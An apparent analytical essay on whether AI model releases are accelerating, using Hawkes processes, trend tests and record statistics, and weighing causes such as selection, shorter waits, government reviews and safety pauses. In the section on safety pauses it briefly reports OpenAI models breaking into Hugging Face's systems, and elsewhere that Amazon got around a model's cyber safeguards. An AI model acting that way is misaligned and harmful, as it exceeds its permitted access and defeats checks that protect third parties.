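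A constant amount of triggering raises the release rate but doesn't make it keep rising. For triggering to explain the whole rise, n would have to grow. Even if labs ignored one another in 2023, n would have to reach 0.79 by 2026 to shorten Segreto's average gap from 38 days to 8 with an unchanged baseline. About four in five releases would then be reactions to earlier ones, which is hard to believe because models take months to build.

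If n is above one, each release triggers more than one other on average, and the rate has no stable level. Sornette (2026) points out in *Transient Supercriticality in Hawkes Processes* that the rate then grows exponentially, by β(n − 1) per unit of time, so the number of events in any finite time stays finite.

### A worked example with three launches

OpenAI and Anthropic launched three flagship models in September 2026: Claude Fable 5.1 on the 1st, GPT-6 Astra on the 3rd and Claude Opus 5.5 on the 22nd. We leave out Sonnet 5.5 and, at first, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, which OpenAI places below Astra in its range (Nicolas, *Von wegen KI-Bremse*, 2026).

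Suppose n is 0.3 and the memory time is five days, so β is 0.2 per day. We set μ to 0.07 per day, which gives an average of 0.1 launches per day, or three in 30 days. If we ignore any effect of launches in August, the rate just before Fable 5.1 is 0.07. The launch raises it by nβ = 0.06. Two days later, the increase has decayed to 0.06 × e^(−0.4) = 0.040, so the rate just before GPT-6 Astra is 0.110.

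| Launch | Rate just before, per day | Part due to earlier launches | Chance that an earlier launch triggered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, September 1 | 0.070 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 3 | 0.110 | 0.040 | 36% |
| Opus 5.5, September 22 | 0.072 | 0.002 | 3% |

The last column is the share of the rate that comes from earlier launches. So even if the model and its parameters are right, GPT-6 Astra was more likely a baseline release than a reaction to Fable 5.1.

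To judge whether the model itself is right, we compare how probable it makes the observed dates. The likelihood of k releases in a window of length T is

$$L=\left[\prod_{i=1}^{k}\lambda(t_i)\right]\exp\left(-\int_0^T\lambda(s)\,ds\right)$$

The product is large if the rate was high when releases happened. The exponential is the probability of no releases at any other time, by the same formula that gives the length of a gap when the rate changes. For the Hawkes process, the integral has a simple form:

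$$\int_0^T\lambda(s)\,ds=\mu T+n\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(1-e^{-\beta(T-t_i)}\right)$$

For the three launches, treated as days 1, 3 and 22 of a 30-day window, the Hawkes model's intensity integrates to 2.94 and its log-likelihood is −10.43. A Poisson process with a constant rate of 0.1 per day has a log-likelihood of −9.91, which makes the dates about 1.7 times as probable. The 19-day gap after GPT-6 Astra is evidence against the Hawkes model, in which each launch triggers 0.3 others on average, even though GPT-6 Astra looks like a reply to Fable 5.1.

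The result can reverse if we count GPT-6 Sol and Luna, released an hour after Opus 5.5, as a fourth launch. If we also shorten the memory time to five hours and raise μ to match four launches, the Hawkes model makes the dates about three times as probable as a constant rate does. But we chose five hours to fit that one close pair of launches. A real analysis would find the values of μ, n and β that maximize the likelihood over the whole record, and would penalize the Hawkes model for its extra parameters.

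After fitting a model, analysts check it by rescaling time. They replace each gap between releases with the number of releases the model predicts for it, which is the area under the fitted rate. This stretches busy periods and compresses quiet ones. If the model is right, the rescaled gaps are independent and follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. In the example with three launches, the gaps of 2 and 19 days become 0.24 and 1.82.

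With a few dozen releases, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test can compare the rescaled gaps with the exponential distribution. *Hawkes Processes* (Laub, Taimre and Pollett, 2015) recommends also plotting each rescaled gap against the next, because a pattern in the plot means the gaps are not independent.

### Two labs that react to each other

The single-stream model doesn't distinguish a rival's reply from a lab's own next release. With two labs, A and B, each lab has its own rate. For lab A it is

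$$\lambda_A(t)=\mu_A+\sum_{\text{A's releases}} n_{AA}\,\beta e^{-\beta(t-t_i)}+\sum_{\text{B's releases}} n_{BA}\,\beta e^{-\beta(t-t_j)}$$

Here n_BA is the average number of A's releases that one release by B directly triggers, and n_AA is the average number that one release by A triggers. Lab B has a matching equation with n_BB and n_AB. If Anthropic's releases triggered OpenAI's but not the reverse, one of n_BA and n_AB would be positive and the other zero.

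An effect can also be negative, so that a release makes others less likely for a while. We would expect this within a lab, since a company that has just launched a model rarely has another one ready, and the gaps between Anthropic's releases are more regular than chance would produce. Between labs, a negative effect would mean that a company waits when a rival has just launched, perhaps to avoid sharing the attention, so rivalry would spread releases out. Negative terms could push the formula's total below zero, which is impossible for a rate. Laub and colleagues describe a version that replaces any negative total with zero.

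Pooling the labs can hide both effects. Suppose two similar labs each have an own effect of −0.3 and a rival effect of +0.3. Each release then lowers the releasing lab's rate by as much as it raises the other's, so the pooled rate doesn't change. The pooled dates could pass every test for a Poisson process even though each lab was reacting to the other.

Estimating a separate effect for every pair of labs would take far more data than we have. The number of branching ratios grows from four with two labs to 49 with seven. Including seven baseline rates and one memory time, an analyst would have to estimate 57 numbers from Segreto's 67 releases. A practical version would use the same two effects for all the labs, one for a lab's own earlier releases and one for its rivals' releases.

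The data must also record the order of events. We know from Willison's post that Anthropic went first on September 22, but a list of dates shows only a tie. Analysts often break ties by adding a random time within the day. This is safer than adding a few random minutes, which would make every tie look like a near-instant reaction. In *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model* (2013), Filimonov and Sornette simulated independent events at seven per second, rounded the times to the second, and then spread the events in each second over a single millisecond. The fitted branching ratio was 0.86, although the true value was zero.

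The exponential form leaves out reactions that change when a model is released without adding a release. If a rival's launch makes a lab release a finished model three weeks early, the lab's rate rises for a few days and then drops below its baseline, because that model is already out. The rise and the drop cancel, so the total number of releases doesn't change. A Hawkes model that allows only increases would fit the rise but miss the drop, and so would count rescheduled releases as extra ones.

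### What clustering does to a trend test

When events come in families, counts vary more than a Poisson process allows. The effect is the same as when one launch adds several rows to a tracker, except that each independent launch now brings a family of releases. Over a long window, a branching ratio of n gives

$$\frac{\text{variance}}{\text{mean}}=\frac{1}{(1-n)^2}$$

The standard error grows by a factor of 1/(1 − n), the square root of this ratio, so a test statistic that assumes independent events has to be multiplied by 1 − n. With n = 0.3, the variance is 2.04 times the Poisson value and the standard error is 1.43 times as large. A z of 2.0 becomes 1.4, and its one-sided p-value rises from 2.3% to 8%.

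| Branching ratio | Variance relative to Poisson | z of 2.0 becomes | Segreto's Laplace statistic of 4.2 becomes | False alarms in a nominal 5% test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.2 | 5% |
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 3.8 | 7% |
| 0.3 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 12% |
| 0.5 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 21% |
| 0.7 | 11.1 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 31% |

The trend in Segreto's pooled dates stays significant in a two-sided test unless n exceeds about 0.53, which would require more than half of all flagship releases to be reactions to other releases. This limit is equivalent to the dispersion ratio of about 4.5 that we found earlier.

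The full effect appears only in windows much longer than the memory time, because shorter windows separate some releases from those they triggered. With n = 0.3 and a five-day memory, a formula from Laub and colleagues' 2024 review gives a variance of 1.4 times the mean for weekly counts, 1.8 for monthly counts and 2.0 for yearly counts. An analyst who used the dispersion of weekly counts to correct a trend over several years would therefore correct too little.

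If rival releases only lead labs to launch finished models sooner, the correction is too large, because moving a launch by a few days creates clusters in weekly counts but barely changes the variance of yearly counts. The September 22 launches fit this explanation better than the standard Hawkes model, since they involved a model that was already complete.

### A rising baseline can look like triggering

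The variance formula also works in reverse. Hardiman and Bouchaud (2014), in *Branching ratio approximation for the self-exciting Hawkes process*, rearrange it to estimate n from the mean and variance of the counts in equal windows:

$$n\approx 1-\sqrt{\frac{\text{mean}}{\text{variance}}}$$

The formula assumes a constant baseline. If the baseline rises, counts are low early and high late, and this extra variance looks like triggering. We can measure the error with an artificial industry whose releases are independent and whose rate in each period equals Segreto's. The true n is zero, but the formula gives about 0.2 with monthly counts, 0.4 with quarterly counts and 0.5 with half-yearly counts. The estimate rises with window length because slow growth accounts for more of the variation in long windows.

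LMMarketCap's monthly counts have the same problem. Their dispersion ratio of 7.2 corresponds to an n of 0.63, and removing the growth trend lowers n to 0.5. But four tracker rows per launch would produce an n of 0.5 even if no lab reacted to another.

Short records add a large random error. If releases were independent and came at a constant rate, the estimate from 12 monthly counts would fall between about −0.7 and 0.3 in 95% of cases.

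Researchers in finance have argued about the same ambiguity for more than a decade. They fit Hawkes models to price changes in S&P 500 index futures, with n measuring how much market activity is triggered by earlier activity. Filimonov and Sornette had found that n rose over the years as trading became automated. Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud (2013), in *Critical reflexivity in financial markets*, instead found that n was close to one throughout 1998 to 2011, which would put the market permanently at the edge of instability.

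Filimonov and Sornette replied with a simulation. For each trading day they generated independent events at a constant rate, set to match the real number of price changes that day. They joined the days into two-month records and fitted a Hawkes model with a constant baseline. The true n was zero, but the estimates stayed near one for almost all of the 14 years.

Much smaller changes were enough to distort the fit. Joining two simulated records that both had an n of 0.5 but had baselines 40% apart gave an estimate of 0.9, and a 60% difference gave an estimate of 1. The rate of AI releases has changed by far more than that since 2023. Rescaling time didn't reveal the error, because the rescaled gaps from the wrong model were still consistent with a Poisson process. Passing this check is therefore weak evidence that labs trigger one another's releases.

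Hardiman and Bouchaud answered partly with an estimator that doesn't depend on the assumed shape of the reaction. On the market data, its estimate of n still approached one as the windows grew longer. They reproduced the rise in n that Filimonov and Sornette had reported when they used windows of a fixed length, but n stayed constant when they halved the window every 18 months to allow for faster trading.

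But they also acknowledged that using long windows attributes slow changes in activity to the Hawkes process, and that n = 1 follows only if that process describes the market exactly. The estimator therefore can't be used to tell whether slow changes come from triggering or from outside, because it assumes one or the other. The rate of AI releases has plainly grown, and money and new labs are obvious outside causes, so we should put slow changes in the baseline.

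Triggering can also be mistaken for a trend. Segreto's release rate grew by about 0.6 per year on a logarithmic scale, or 0.0016 per day. A Hawkes process with almost no baseline, a memory time of ten days and an n of 1.016 would grow at the same rate. Almost every release would then be a reaction to another, which isn't plausible, but the dates could hardly rule it out. Sornette estimates that it takes about 2,000 events to have an even chance of showing that n is above one when its true value is 1.05. By the same formula, it would take about 19,000 events for an n of 1.016.

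The pattern of short gaps can separate the two explanations. Baseline releases occur independently of recent ones, whereas triggered releases follow the releases that prompted them at typical delays. A smooth trend can shorten all gaps, but it can't produce an excess of launches two days after a rival's.

Sornette tested how well this works on simulated records of several hundred events. In some records, outside events became five times as frequent for a while. A method that allowed only for triggering misclassified this surge as a burst with n above one in 2.5% of cases. A method that also allowed for an outside cause made this error in 0.5% of cases, but it wrongly attributed 12.5% of the genuine triggered bursts to outside causes.

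Those results used the correct memory time. In a similar comparison, assuming a memory twice as long as the true one raised the false alarm rate from 4% to 34%, because outside events then looked like late reactions. A memory of several months would be even riskier for AI releases, since such a slow reaction is almost the same as a trend.

*Modeling and Applications of Discrete-Time Hawkes Processes* (Brisley, 2025) deals with this by assuming from the start that long-delayed reactions are unlikely, so the model treats slow changes as part of the baseline. The model also uses counts at regular intervals, such as releases per day, so it doesn't need invented times for releases that share a date.

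### Comparing four models

An analyst can fit the same release dates with models that include a trend, triggering, both or neither. *Hawkes process model with a time-dependent background rate* (2017) does this for financial data with a baseline flexible enough to follow almost any slow change. We have few releases, so an exponential trend is a safer choice.

| Model | Rate | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
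| Constant | μ | 1 |
| Trend | μe^(bt) | 2 |
| Hawkes | μ + reactions | 3 |
| Hawkes with trend | μe^(bt) + reactions | 4 |

A model with more parameters always fits at least as well, so the comparison needs a penalty. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is

$$\text{BIC}=-2\ln L+k\ln N$$

where k is now the number of parameters and N the number of releases. The model with the lowest BIC wins. With 67 releases, each extra parameter costs 4.2. On Segreto's counts, the trend lowers −2 ln L by 19.1 compared with a constant rate, so it easily repays its cost. Adding triggering to the trend costs another 8.4, for n and β, and yearly counts can't show whether the improvement would be large enough. That requires the exact dates.

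A plain Hawkes model could fit better than a constant-rate model because it captures the trend in releases, so the useful comparison is between a trend-only model and a Hawkes model that includes the trend.

We can estimate how much data this comparison needs. For weak triggering, the standard error of n is roughly

$$\text{SE}(\hat n)\approx\sqrt{\frac{2}{\beta T}}$$

This is the square root of twice the memory time divided by the length of the record. A longer memory makes n harder to estimate because more releases fall within the reaction period by chance. The table shows how many releases are needed for an 80% chance of detecting triggering, at an average of one release every 8 days. It also allows for randomness in how many releases are triggered. The figures are rough, and the smallest are probably too low.

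| True n | 5-day memory, known beforehand | 5-day memory, BIC | 30-day memory, known beforehand | 30-day memory, BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 800 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 21,000 |
| 0.3 | 90 | 250 | 520 | 1,900 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 80 | 190 | 600 |

The columns for a known memory use a one-sided 5% test. BIC requires stronger evidence, partly because it penalizes estimating the memory as an extra parameter. At one release every 8 days, 250 releases would take five and a half years, and 1,900 would take more than 40.

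Segreto's record has fewer releases but covers 1,221 days, so the standard error of n is about 0.09 for a five-day reaction and 0.22 for a 30-day one. If the true n were 0.3, selecting by BIC would pick the Hawkes model with a trend about 60% of the time when reactions take five days, but less than 10% when they take 30. The exact dates could therefore reveal strong, fast reactions, but finding none would be only weak evidence against slower ones.

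Conferences and holidays can lead several labs to release models in the same weeks, which makes reactions to rival releases harder to detect. To allow for this, we would have to let the baseline rise and fall within a year. By the same approximation, letting the baseline vary freely over periods of 60 days or more removes over half of the information about a five-day reaction and about 99% for a 30-day one.

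### Patents, infections and launches

The closest known use of a Hawkes model in this area concerns AI patents. *Coupled-NeuralHP* (Rafe and Das, 2026) models monthly counts of AI-related patent documents in eight fields, such as vision, speech and hardware, drawn from 7.1 million US patent documents published from 2014 to 2023. In the model, publications in one field can raise the rate in another. The paper also links the patents to an index of Google searches for AI terms.

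They trained the model on earlier years and used it to predict the counts for 2023. Its typical error was 471, versus 532 for a simpler self-exciting Hawkes model. The 95% interval for the 471 runs from 362 to 556, which includes 532, so the improvement could be due to chance. Letting public interest influence the patent rate made the forecasts worse. They also tested for a sudden change around the AI milestones of 2022, which included the image generators DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion, and found no robust break.

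We could learn little about rival launches from even a convincing fit to patents. Rafe and Das model excitation between fields of technology, not between companies. The patent office also sets the publication dates, so a lab can't time a patent's publication to follow a competitor's launch by an hour, as it can with its own launches.

Sornette's analysis of a 2015 outbreak of the respiratory disease MERS in South Korea shows what better evidence would look like. It used only 135 cases, with dates that were also accurate just to the day. But the memory time came from a separate study, which had found an average of 12.6 days between a patient's first symptoms and those of the people they infected. Investigators had also traced 98 transmissions, so Sornette could check the results. The model estimated that the first patient had infected about 27 people, and contact tracing had found 26.

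The equivalent of contact tracing for AI labs would be emails, planning documents or testimony that show why a launch date moved. A dozen well-documented cases could establish how quickly labs react to a rival's release, and whether they release extra models or only release finished ones sooner.

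## What besides faster research can make releases more frequent?

After finishing a model, a lab decides whether and when to release it. Either decision can change the release rate even if the speed of research stays the same. Below, λ(t) is the rate at which labs finish models, which reflects research speed more closely than the rate at which they announce them.

### Which models come out

If labs release a share p(t) of the models they finish, the observed rate is

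$$\lambda_{\text{released}}(t)=p(t)\,\lambda(t)$$

If a lab finishes 12 models a year and starts releasing eight of them instead of four, its release rate doubles without any more research. The formula has the same form as the one for a tracker that misses some releases, so we can't tell from release dates alone whether p (the share of finished models released) or λ (the rate at which models are finished) has changed.

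But p can't exceed one, which limits how much selection can explain. Segreto's release rate was 4.3 times as high in 2026 as in 2023. If labs finished flagships at a constant rate, they must have shelved at least 77% of those they finished in 2023. That share is hard to believe, even though outsiders don't hear about every abandoned model. Announced cases are rare. In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger TheZvi describes Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as the first model since GPT-2 that a lab initially kept from the public altogether.

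Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026. In April the company shared it only with selected partners because it could find and exploit security flaws. A counting rule that ignores invitation-only previews leaves out this model, which Anthropic considered significantly more capable than Opus 4.6, its strongest public model early in the year. Fable 5, which the public got in June, was a newer model. In this case, stricter selection of which models to release made releases less frequent than research alone would have.

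A company's choice of which models to release can also favour one kind over another. Learn Prompting's *New Models From Google, Anthropic, and OpenAI, and an AGI Claim* notes that Google released three Flash models in six weeks in the summer of 2026, while Gemini 3.5 Pro, announced as "coming soon" at its developer conference, still hadn't appeared. Google may not have finished the Pro model, or may have chosen not to release it. Either way, the cheaper Flash models raised Google's release count.

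Selection leaves no distinctive pattern in the dates, so an analyst has to look for it in other records, such as system cards, the safety reports that labs publish about their models. The analyst can then correct for it by adding the withheld models that labs have disclosed and repeating the count. Adding Mythos Preview gives Anthropic one more event in 2026, which is too few to matter for the trend.

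The number of finished models depends partly on what a lab wants to sell. Anthropic evaluates several snapshots of a model, taken at different points in training, before deciding what to release. A lab that trains almost continuously could turn many of these snapshots into products.

### How long finished models wait

Suppose a lab finishes a model on day c and releases it after a wait of D(c) days, on day c + D(c). During a short interval dc, the lab finishes λ dc models. If the wait is changing at a rate of D′ days per day, those models come out over an interval of (1 + D′) dc. The release rate is therefore

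$$\lambda_{\text{released}}=\frac{\lambda}{1+D'}$$

The formula holds as long as D′ is above −1, so that models come out in the order in which the lab finished them.

Suppose the wait shrinks steadily from 210 to 60 days over 600 days of completions. Then D′ is −150/600, or −0.25, and the release rate is λ/0.75, a third higher than λ. For a lab that finishes one model every 30 days, the model finished on day 0 comes out on day 210, and the one finished on day 600 comes out on day 660. These two releases are 450 days apart with 20 gaps between them, so each gap lasts 22.5 days.

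Once the wait stops shrinking, the gaps return to 30 days. A constant short wait produces no more releases per year than a constant long one. Releases speed up while the lab works through its backlog, and the number of extra releases is λ times the reduction in the wait, or five in this example. Random variation in the wait doesn't create a trend either. If models are finished as a Poisson process with a constant rate and the distribution of waits doesn't change, the releases also form a Poisson process with that rate.

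The first wait in the example is close to GPT-4's. LifeArchitect's page *GPT-4* says the model finished training in August 2022, about seven months before its launch. It also quotes OpenAI's technical paper, which says the company spent eight months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration. OpenAI's *GPT-4* (2023) instead gives six months for making the model safer and more aligned. More recent waits look much shorter.

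| Model | Earliest known stage | Public release | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Training ends, August 2022 | March 14, 2023 | About 210 |
| GPT-5.5 | Main training reportedly ends, late March 2026 | April 23, 2026 | About 30 |
| GPT-5.6 | Partners get a preview, June 26, 2026 | July 9, 2026 | 13 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI reports early safety results, August 7, 2026 | September 3, 2026 | 27 |

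These figures measure different things. GPT-5.6 and Astra had passed through earlier stages before the dates in the table, so their real waits were longer. The reports about GPT-5.5 may have concerned a later stage of training. According to a Financial Times report summarized in The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, testing time also fell, from six months for GPT-4 to just days for o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025. The report's sources said OpenAI wanted to keep up with competitors.

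Delaying a release is also expensive. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser quoted by Willison (2026), argues that labs recoup much of a model's training cost in the few months after its release, before competing models push prices down. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* describes an industry whose leader changes every few months. If a lab held back a model for as long as OpenAI held back GPT-4, the model could be out of date before it earned anything.

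Waits have probably shrunk, but that can't account for much of the rise in releases. At the 2023 rate, Segreto's seven labs would have released about 33 flagships by mid-July 2026, but they released 67. If all seven had cut their waits from 210 days to zero, releasing the backlog would have supplied only about six of the 34 extra releases. Waits are also already down to weeks, so labs can't shorten them much further.

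When completion dates are available, an analyst can remove the effect by using them instead of release dates. This introduces a different bias, because models that labs have finished but not yet released are missing from the end of the record. If finished models can wait up to two months for release, the analyst should leave out the last two months of completions.

### Government limits and safety pauses

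During 2026 the US government started to influence when labs released their strongest models. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* criticizes the White House's intervention over Mythos as improvised, since no law specifically authorized the White House to block a model and it had no concrete thresholds for doing so. On June 2 President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary testing before release. *GPT-5.6 arrives, but only for approved partners* reports Ball's view that the order's requests for 30-day reviews in effect created an involuntary licensing system.

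Fable 5 was the first model to be withdrawn, three days after its public launch. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* explains that a US directive barred non-citizens from using it, and Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from other users, so it suspended access for everyone. The directive reportedly came after Amazon found a way around the safeguards meant to stop the model from searching for security flaws. Anthropic restored access on July 1, after building a system to block the technique.

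Before OpenAI publicly released GPT-5.6, two White House offices asked the company to restrict it to approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first such request to an American company. During the limited preview, officials approved access "customer by customer", according to a memo by Altman that The Information obtained. OpenAI released the model to the public on July 9, after further government testing. A White House official told Axios in *Scoop* (2026) that OpenAI had not needed permission and that decisions on timing "rest entirely with the companies".

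A review of fixed length delays releases without permanently slowing them. If every model suddenly had to wait an extra 30 days, an industry that releases one every 8 days would release about four fewer in the first month and then return to its old rate. Ending the reviews would release the four delayed models in a burst, which could look like an acceleration. An analyst could check for this by comparing American labs with Chinese ones, which don't go through these reviews. GPT-5.6's restricted preview lasted 13 days and ended a week before Segreto's count did, so it didn't change that total.

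A pause in training, by contrast, delays completion and so temporarily lowers λ itself. On August 7, OpenAI said it would slow development of its upcoming model Astra because it couldn't rule out that the model had critical cyber capabilities (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, on the latest models it meant to release. The company paused training to strengthen its security after its models broke into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face.

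The company also paused its largest planned training run and restarted it on August 28, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI launched no flagship for 56 days, from GPT-5.6 to Astra, and then released GPT-6 Sol and Luna 19 days later. The safety work explains part of the difference between the two gaps, so the short second gap is poor evidence of faster research. The restarted run was for future versions of Astra, so the pause could also have delayed later releases.

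### Conferences, holidays and share offerings

If a lab holds its models for a fixed release date, a model's wait is one day shorter for each day later it is ready. D′ is then −1, so the denominator in the delay formula is zero and all the models come out at once. Developer conferences have roughly this effect. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol in the week of its DevDay conference in September 2026. 新智元 reported that Altman said shortly before the conference that, for the first time he could remember, OpenAI had "too much to ship".

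Altman's other explanation for that month's launches, the end of the summer holidays, has some support from earlier years. Fortune (2024) reported that Google, Meta, OpenAI and the research institute AI2 all released models within several days in late September 2024. September also had the most entries of any month in LLM Gateway's list for 2024 and in the eleven months up to October 2026 that LMMarketCap covers.

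LMMarketCap lists 36 new models in August 2026, though, more than twice as many as in June. If holidays had been holding releases back, August should have been quiet. Safety work had also delayed GPT-6 Astra, the biggest launch of early September. Holidays may have shifted a few dates, but they don't explain September's releases.

A seasonal pattern can distort comparisons between different parts of the year, though it can't make the rate rise over several years. LMMarketCap's eleven monthly counts start in winter, with a low of ten in January, and end just after the September peak. The doubling time of 6.6 months estimated from them could therefore be partly seasonal, but less than a year of data isn't enough to tell how much. Segreto's 2026 count stops in July, so comparing it with all of 2025 understates the rise if autumn is usually busy.

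Comparing the same part of each year avoids this. Between January 1 and November 6, under the main counting rule, Anthropic had 3 releases in 2024, 5 in 2025 and 10 in 2026. If the rate had been the same in all three years, the chance of 10 or more of the 18 falling in 2026 would be about 4%. The rise remains, although discarding the other weeks weakens the test.

With a longer record, an analyst can keep every date and add calendar terms to the trend:

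$$\lambda(t)=e^{a+bt+c\sin(2\pi t)+d\cos(2\pi t)+fH(t)}$$

Time t is in years, so the sine and cosine together describe one busy season and one quiet season a year. H(t) is 1 during special weeks, such as major conference weeks, and 0 otherwise. The analyst has to choose these weeks from published calendars before looking at the releases. A separate term for every month would add 11 parameters, which is too many for 67 releases.

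The model needs a term like H(t) for Lunar New Year because the holiday's date changes each year. Four Chinese labs released flagship models in the week before the 2026 holiday, according to 新智元. At the average pace of the ten labs it counted, the chance of four or more such releases in a given week is 0.7%, so the timing was probably deliberate. The holiday fell on January 29 in 2025 and February 17 in 2026, so an analyst who compared the two Februaries would mistake the change in date for growth in the release rate.

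新智元 also reports four flagship model releases between April 20 and 24. No comparable holiday explains them, but if releases came at random, a five-day cluster of that size would appear at some point in the first nine months of the year about 30% of the time.

Share offerings may also influence when models are released. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, 2026, three days before Anthropic's shares began trading. 钛媒体 thinks OpenAI was trying to undercut Anthropic on price just before investors valued it, and to show that its own losses could shrink. But OpenAI had planned to release the model in October and had spent a month reworking it, so the model may just have been ready by then. The timing could also be a coincidence, since at one OpenAI launch every 36 days, the chance of at least one in any given week is almost one in five.

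In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that both companies were preparing share offerings while taking different positions on safety pauses, which could put them on different release schedules. If offerings affect launch timing, we would expect launches to cluster before an offering and slow down afterwards. An analyst could mark those weeks in H(t), but with only one or two offerings the estimated effect would be very uncertain.

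### Smaller updates

Segreto attributes part of the most recent halving in the gap between releases to a "one-time unlock", in which labs stopped saving improvements for an annual flagship and began shipping smaller updates. Goldman (2026) describes the same change in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 amid a shift to rapid-fire AI updates*. GPT-5.5 arrived six weeks after GPT-5.4, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, acknowledged that with so many releases "it's probably getting hard to distinguish one from another".

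Each lab can make this switch only once, but the industry's release rate can rise for years if labs switch at different times. Suppose seven labs each go from two releases a year to eight, with one lab switching every six months. The industry's total climbs from 14 a year to 56 over three years and then levels off. A trend test on those three years would find a steady rise, and an exponential curve fitted to them would wrongly predict further growth.

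Within one lab, the switch looks like a jump in the release rate, which then levels off, while the average improvement per release falls by the same factor. Segreto therefore looks for gaps that shorten while the improvement per release stays the same, as a sign of real acceleration.

Price competition also encourages small updates. Last Week in AI (2026) lists several cheaper models from late September. Claude Opus 5.5 cost 40% less than Opus 5, and a week later OpenAI launched GPT-6.1 Sol, which nearly matches GPT-6 Astra at a lower price. Models that match an older one at a lower price are best counted separately from those that do something new.

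A stricter remedy is to count only new base models, which a lab trains from scratch. According to IT之家, Noah Faro, the technical lead of the AI finance company Farsight, told CNBC that most of the updates from Anthropic, Meta and Google in the busy first week of September 2026 built on existing models, unlike GPT-6 Astra. Counting only base models would reduce the four labs' launches that week to perhaps one event, and the cluster would disappear.

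Few events would remain if we counted only models trained from scratch. According to Creative Collaboration's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5* (2026), OpenAI had not trained a new base model from scratch since GPT-4.5, which came out 14 months earlier. Of the eight OpenAI releases in 2025 under the main counting rule, only GPT-4.5 would count. Reliably detecting even a tripling of the rate requires about seven events in the first period, so we could test only the pooled count from many labs. Labs also don't always disclose which models they trained from scratch.

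Counting system cards is a rough substitute. OpenAI (2026) documented GPT-6 Sol and Luna in an appendix to the GPT-6 Astra card, so counting only separate cards would include GPT-6 once, while the main rule counts it twice. But labs decide which models get their own card, and a change in that practice would alter the count just as a change in naming does.

### More computers and more people

A lab with more chips and more researchers can develop several models at the same time. Its release rate λ really rises, but each researcher and chip may be no more productive than before. A bigger budget could therefore produce the same release dates as AI that speeds up its own development.

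Bigger budgets alone could make releases much more frequent. According to IT之家, the research firm Gartner expects worldwide spending on AI to reach $2.59 trillion in 2026, 47% more than in 2025, with over half of it going to infrastructure. If labs' budgets grew that fast and models cost the same to develop, the number of models would also grow by 47% a year. Segreto's release rate grew by about 83% a year, so on a logarithmic scale, budgets would account for almost two-thirds of the growth.

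That is only an illustration, because Gartner's total includes spending by AI customers, and budgets at the leading labs may have grown faster. But if each new flagship costs more than the last, a larger budget pays for fewer additional models.

Growth in resources would normally appear as a gradual rise in the release rate, with no jump and no drop in the improvement per release. Faster research would look the same, so an analyst needs data on the labs' inputs to separate the two. In the Poisson regression used earlier, the expected count is proportional to Eᵢ, the length of each period. Replacing Eᵢ with the length multiplied by the compute available for research would make b measure the growth in releases per unit of compute. The number of researchers could replace compute in this calculation, but outsiders rarely have reliable figures for either.

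Labs do have those figures. In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic acknowledged that the model's improvement was above the previous trend but attributed this to factors other than AI-accelerated research. It held that conclusion "with less confidence than for any prior model".

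## Do benchmark records come faster?

Small updates, renamed models and cheaper versions of old models all add to the release count without adding a better model. Counting only benchmark records, meaning releases that score higher than every earlier one, excludes many of these. Gaps in a tracker also matter less, because omitting a model that set no record doesn't change the list of records.

Epoch AI's table of ECI scores lists 225 models released between GPT-4 and August 13, 2026, and only 17 of them set a record. Whether a release sets a record depends on every release before it, so records need their own null hypothesis rather than a Poisson process with a constant rate.

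### Records by luck alone

Suppose that n attempts are equally good and only luck separates their scores. Each attempt is then equally likely to be the best, so the chance that the latest one is a record is 1/n. Adding up these chances gives the expected number of records:

$$1+\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{3}+\dots+\frac{1}{n}\approx \ln n+0.58$$

Ten attempts produce 2.9 records on average, 100 produce 5.2 and 1,000 produce 7.5. Each tenfold increase adds about 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10. Alfréd Rényi proved in 1962 that these records are independent of one another, so a record now doesn't change the chance that a later attempt will set one.

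If labs make attempts at a steady pace, records set by luck become rarer over time, so even a constant rate of records is evidence of improvement. GPT-4 was the fifth of the 230 models in Epoch AI's table. If all 230 were equally good, we would expect 3.7 more records after GPT-4. There were 17, which is more than luck can plausibly explain.

Lucky records can keep coming if the number of attempts grows. The statistician Mark Yang modelled this in 1975, with Olympic records in mind. If the number of attempts grows by a factor of r each period, the latest period's share of all attempts so far settles at

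$$1-\frac{1}{r}$$

That share is also the chance that the latest period contains a new record. If the number of potential athletes grows by 8% between Games, only about 7% of Games would break a given record by luck. Segreto's release rate grew by 83% a year, which gives a 45% chance of a record by luck in any year, or about one such record every 20 months. The ECI has had about six records a year since 2024.

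### Records under steady progress

A more realistic null hypothesis is that models improve at a steady pace, with random variation around the trend. Rocco Ballerini and Sidney Resnick studied this case in the 1980s and showed that the share of releases that set a record settles at a constant. Older models eventually score too low to matter, so each new release has to beat only the recent ones, and their number doesn't grow.

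The result has a simple form if the variation follows a Gumbel distribution, a bell-shaped curve with a longer upper tail. Suppose labs release a models a year, the trend rises by v points a year, and the variation has scale s. The trend then rises by v/a points between releases, and the expected number of records per year is

$$R=a\left(1-e^{-v/(as)}\right)$$

When a is large, R approaches v/s. More frequent releases therefore raise the record rate, but only up to a limit. With s set to 2 points, the formula gives these numbers of records per year:

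| Releases per year | Trend of 6 points a year | 14 points a year | 28 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.6 | 5.0 | 7.5 |
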